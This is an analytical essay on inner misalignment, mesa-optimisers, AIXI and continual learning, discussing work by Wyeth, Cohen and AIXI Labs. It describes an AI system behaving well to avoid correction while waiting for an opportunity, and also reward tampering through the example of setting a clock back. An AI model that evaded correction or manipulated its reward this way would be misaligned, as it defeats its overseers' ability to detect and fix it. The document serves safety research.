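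Some researchers still expect the training phase to matter most, because they think a system will probably acquire its general abilities and most of its goals before release. If they are right, testing at release would catch a large share of the problems. It would miss problems that later learning creates, and it could also miss a goal the system acquired in training.

### Whether inner misalignment needs a training phase

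*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) named this last problem. Developers specify an objective, and training finds a model that scores well on it. The model may itself be an optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the developers' objective. Inner alignment is the task of making the two objectives match. Suppose developers train a robot to reach offices on time in a town where the quickest route always has yellow street lamps. The robot might learn to seek out yellow lamps instead. It would do well throughout training, but in the next town, where the yellow lamps lead to the harbour, it would go there instead of to the office.

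On one view, this failure depends on a training phase. Training sets the robot's parameters before some of the relevant information is available, and the robot then has to handle that information with those parameters. If its designers could re-optimise every parameter on all the data before each action, any remaining failure would be a fault in the objective itself, which researchers call outer misalignment.

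Opponents of this view reply that the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* requires only two objectives that differ. Real online learners also make only a small adjustment after each step instead of re-optimising everything, so today's action comes from parameters that earlier data shaped. A process that can produce a lamp-follower before release can also produce one afterwards. Continual correction helps if the robot's first mistake is visible and the robot survives it. It would help less with a system that understood the process, because it could behave well to avoid being corrected and wait for a better opportunity.

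AIXI comes closest to re-optimising everything before each action. Wyeth discusses what this means for safety in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026). A commenter there objected that AIXI cannot capture inner alignment problems, because whoever defines the agent writes in its goal. Wyeth agreed that there was a major obstacle, but described a close analogue of inner misalignment. AIXI has to learn how its rewards are generated, because that mechanism is part of its environment. If a harmful hypothesis has too much weight in the prior, AIXI may keep a false belief about what brings reward. It would still be maximising expected reward, but it might appear to an observer to be pursuing the wrong goal.

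Suppose an agent's present routine has a value of 0.6, and it has two hypotheses left, which disagree only about what a button does. H, which is true, predicts that pressing it will end all reward, while M predicts a reward of 1 forever. The two have made identical predictions so far, so Bayes' rule has never shifted weight between them. If M has a weight of w, pressing the button has an expected value of w, and the agent will press it if w is above 0.6. The press would refute M, but only after ending all reward. For a pure predictor, M's error would be one of the limited number of mistakes that Solomonoff's theorem allows.

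*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) gives a general reason to expect hypotheses like M. A rich enough set of hypotheses contains some harmful optimisers. A powerful search keeps only the hypotheses that score very well, and these will include some of the harmful ones. The argument does not depend on a training phase, and the essay applies it to Solomonoff induction as well as to neural networks.

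A preference for short programs doesn't clearly solve the problem. A program that predicts a town full of people already has to describe goals and planning, so turning it into a harmful optimiser with goals and plans of its own may take few extra bits. A penalty for slow programs doesn't clearly work either. One such penalty counts each doubling of running time as one more bit of length, but a harmful program could spread a long calculation over the years in which people expect it to run anyway.

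Michael Cohen and his co-authors proposed a different safeguard in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, also from 2021. Their agent learns online by imitating a demonstrator, and asks for help whenever plausible models give different probabilities. The newcomer would ask somebody about the button, since H and M differ on it. As long as H remains among the plausible models, M can only match it or trigger a question, which limits how much a mesa-optimiser could achieve. The method needs somebody who can answer the questions, and the limit holds only if one of the models is correct, which nobody can confirm for a network trained on much of the internet. The paper still treats inner misalignment as a problem that can arise without a separate training phase.

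### Whether trained systems are becoming more like AIXI

In safety research, Wyeth places AIXI halfway between mainstream machine learning and the abstract study of ideal agents that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made well known. He thinks AIXI describes future systems at a useful level of detail, as planners that pursue goals using a predictive model that keeps learning and that people can't fully read. Pretrained language models fit the predictive part fairly well. Reinforcement learning fits less well, because it produces a policy that doesn't expose any explicit planning. Wyeth also admits that AIXI may make a system's internals look more accessible than they are.

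AIXI appeals to safety researchers in large part because its predictions and its goal are separate. They can make the predictions more cautious or shorten the horizon, then work out the effects. This would be harder in a system that truly merged learning and planning. Wyeth's approach can do without separate phases for learning and inference, but it still relies on AIXI having separate parts.

Wyeth expects the learning and inference phases to blur in practice. Developers want to run their systems on tasks that last for weeks, and he thinks they will probably update the weights from rewards many times during a task. A system would then receive rewards throughout its working life, much as AIXI does. Wyeth considers three reasons it might not pursue them. The move from training to deployment might change how rewards affect it. It might reflect on itself as it became more capable, and stop pursuing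 reward. Or it might have been pursuing a substitute all along that matched reward until circumstances changed.

Wyeth has become less worried about the second and third. Developers reward these systems on a very wide range of tasks, and he suggests that a system that generalises well enough to be dangerous may also generalise to pursuing reward. He also asks why a change of date could upset a system's goals but not its abilities.

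One answer is that prediction errors can correct a system's beliefs without correcting its goals. A system with a false belief about the bus timetable gets evidence against it every morning. But a system that wants something other than reward can correctly predict every bus, and even its own rewards, without changing what it wants. Feedback on its actions could correct the goal, but only if the goal led to actions that people noticed and penalised. Wyeth's argument is therefore stronger for abilities than for goals, and he says he is still confused about parts of it.

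In July 2026 AIXI Labs, where Hutter is research director, announced a research programme based on a related claim, that reinforcement-learning agents with long horizons and continual learning converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. The organisation says the claim needs to be made more rigorous, and that it is unsure what path the convergence takes or how close to AIXI the agents get. It also doesn't yet know how limits on computation and model size affect a system's preference for simple explanations, or how best to model agents that reason about themselves as they improve.

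A commenter on the announcement thought it plausible that theorists can define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but saw little reason to believe that the systems developers train form such a series, because AIXI solves a different problem. AIXI maximises whatever number it receives as reward, whereas developers use reward as a signal to obtain a certain kind of behaviour. Suppose an employer pays an employee a bonus whenever the office clock shows that they arrived on time. If the employee learns to set the clock back, they can collect the bonus, which is all AIXI's problem requires, while still arriving late.

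The commenter argued that this difference already shapes how developers work. They pretrain models on human text, which makes it easier to predict how the models will generalise, and then use reinforcement learning with a fairly secure reward on separate episodes, which people can judge because each one ends. The commenter expected developers to adopt longer tasks and continual learning only if systems can still learn what people want from rewards. The commenter therefore thought research should start from assistance games, in which a system tries to work out what a person wants and treats rewards and other signals as evidence.

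AIXI Labs' replies to critics in the same discussion don't settle this. In one reply, it said that language models are the best known approximation of AIXI and that it is developing a theory to understand them. When another reader feared that a working variant of AIXI would be dangerous, it replied that it would, if anything, advise against training language models to be more like AIXI. The first reply fits the evidence that trained networks can come close to Bayesian mixtures in prediction, but it doesn't show that the same networks come to treat reward as AIXI does.

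The commenter's objection is about what the reward means, so it leaves open whether learning should ever stop. A system could learn continually about what people want without a training phase in the usual sense. But the objection does give a reason for separate phases other than saving computation. For example, if the newcomer works a trial week, the employer can check the office clock against a wristwatch before the bonuses begin.
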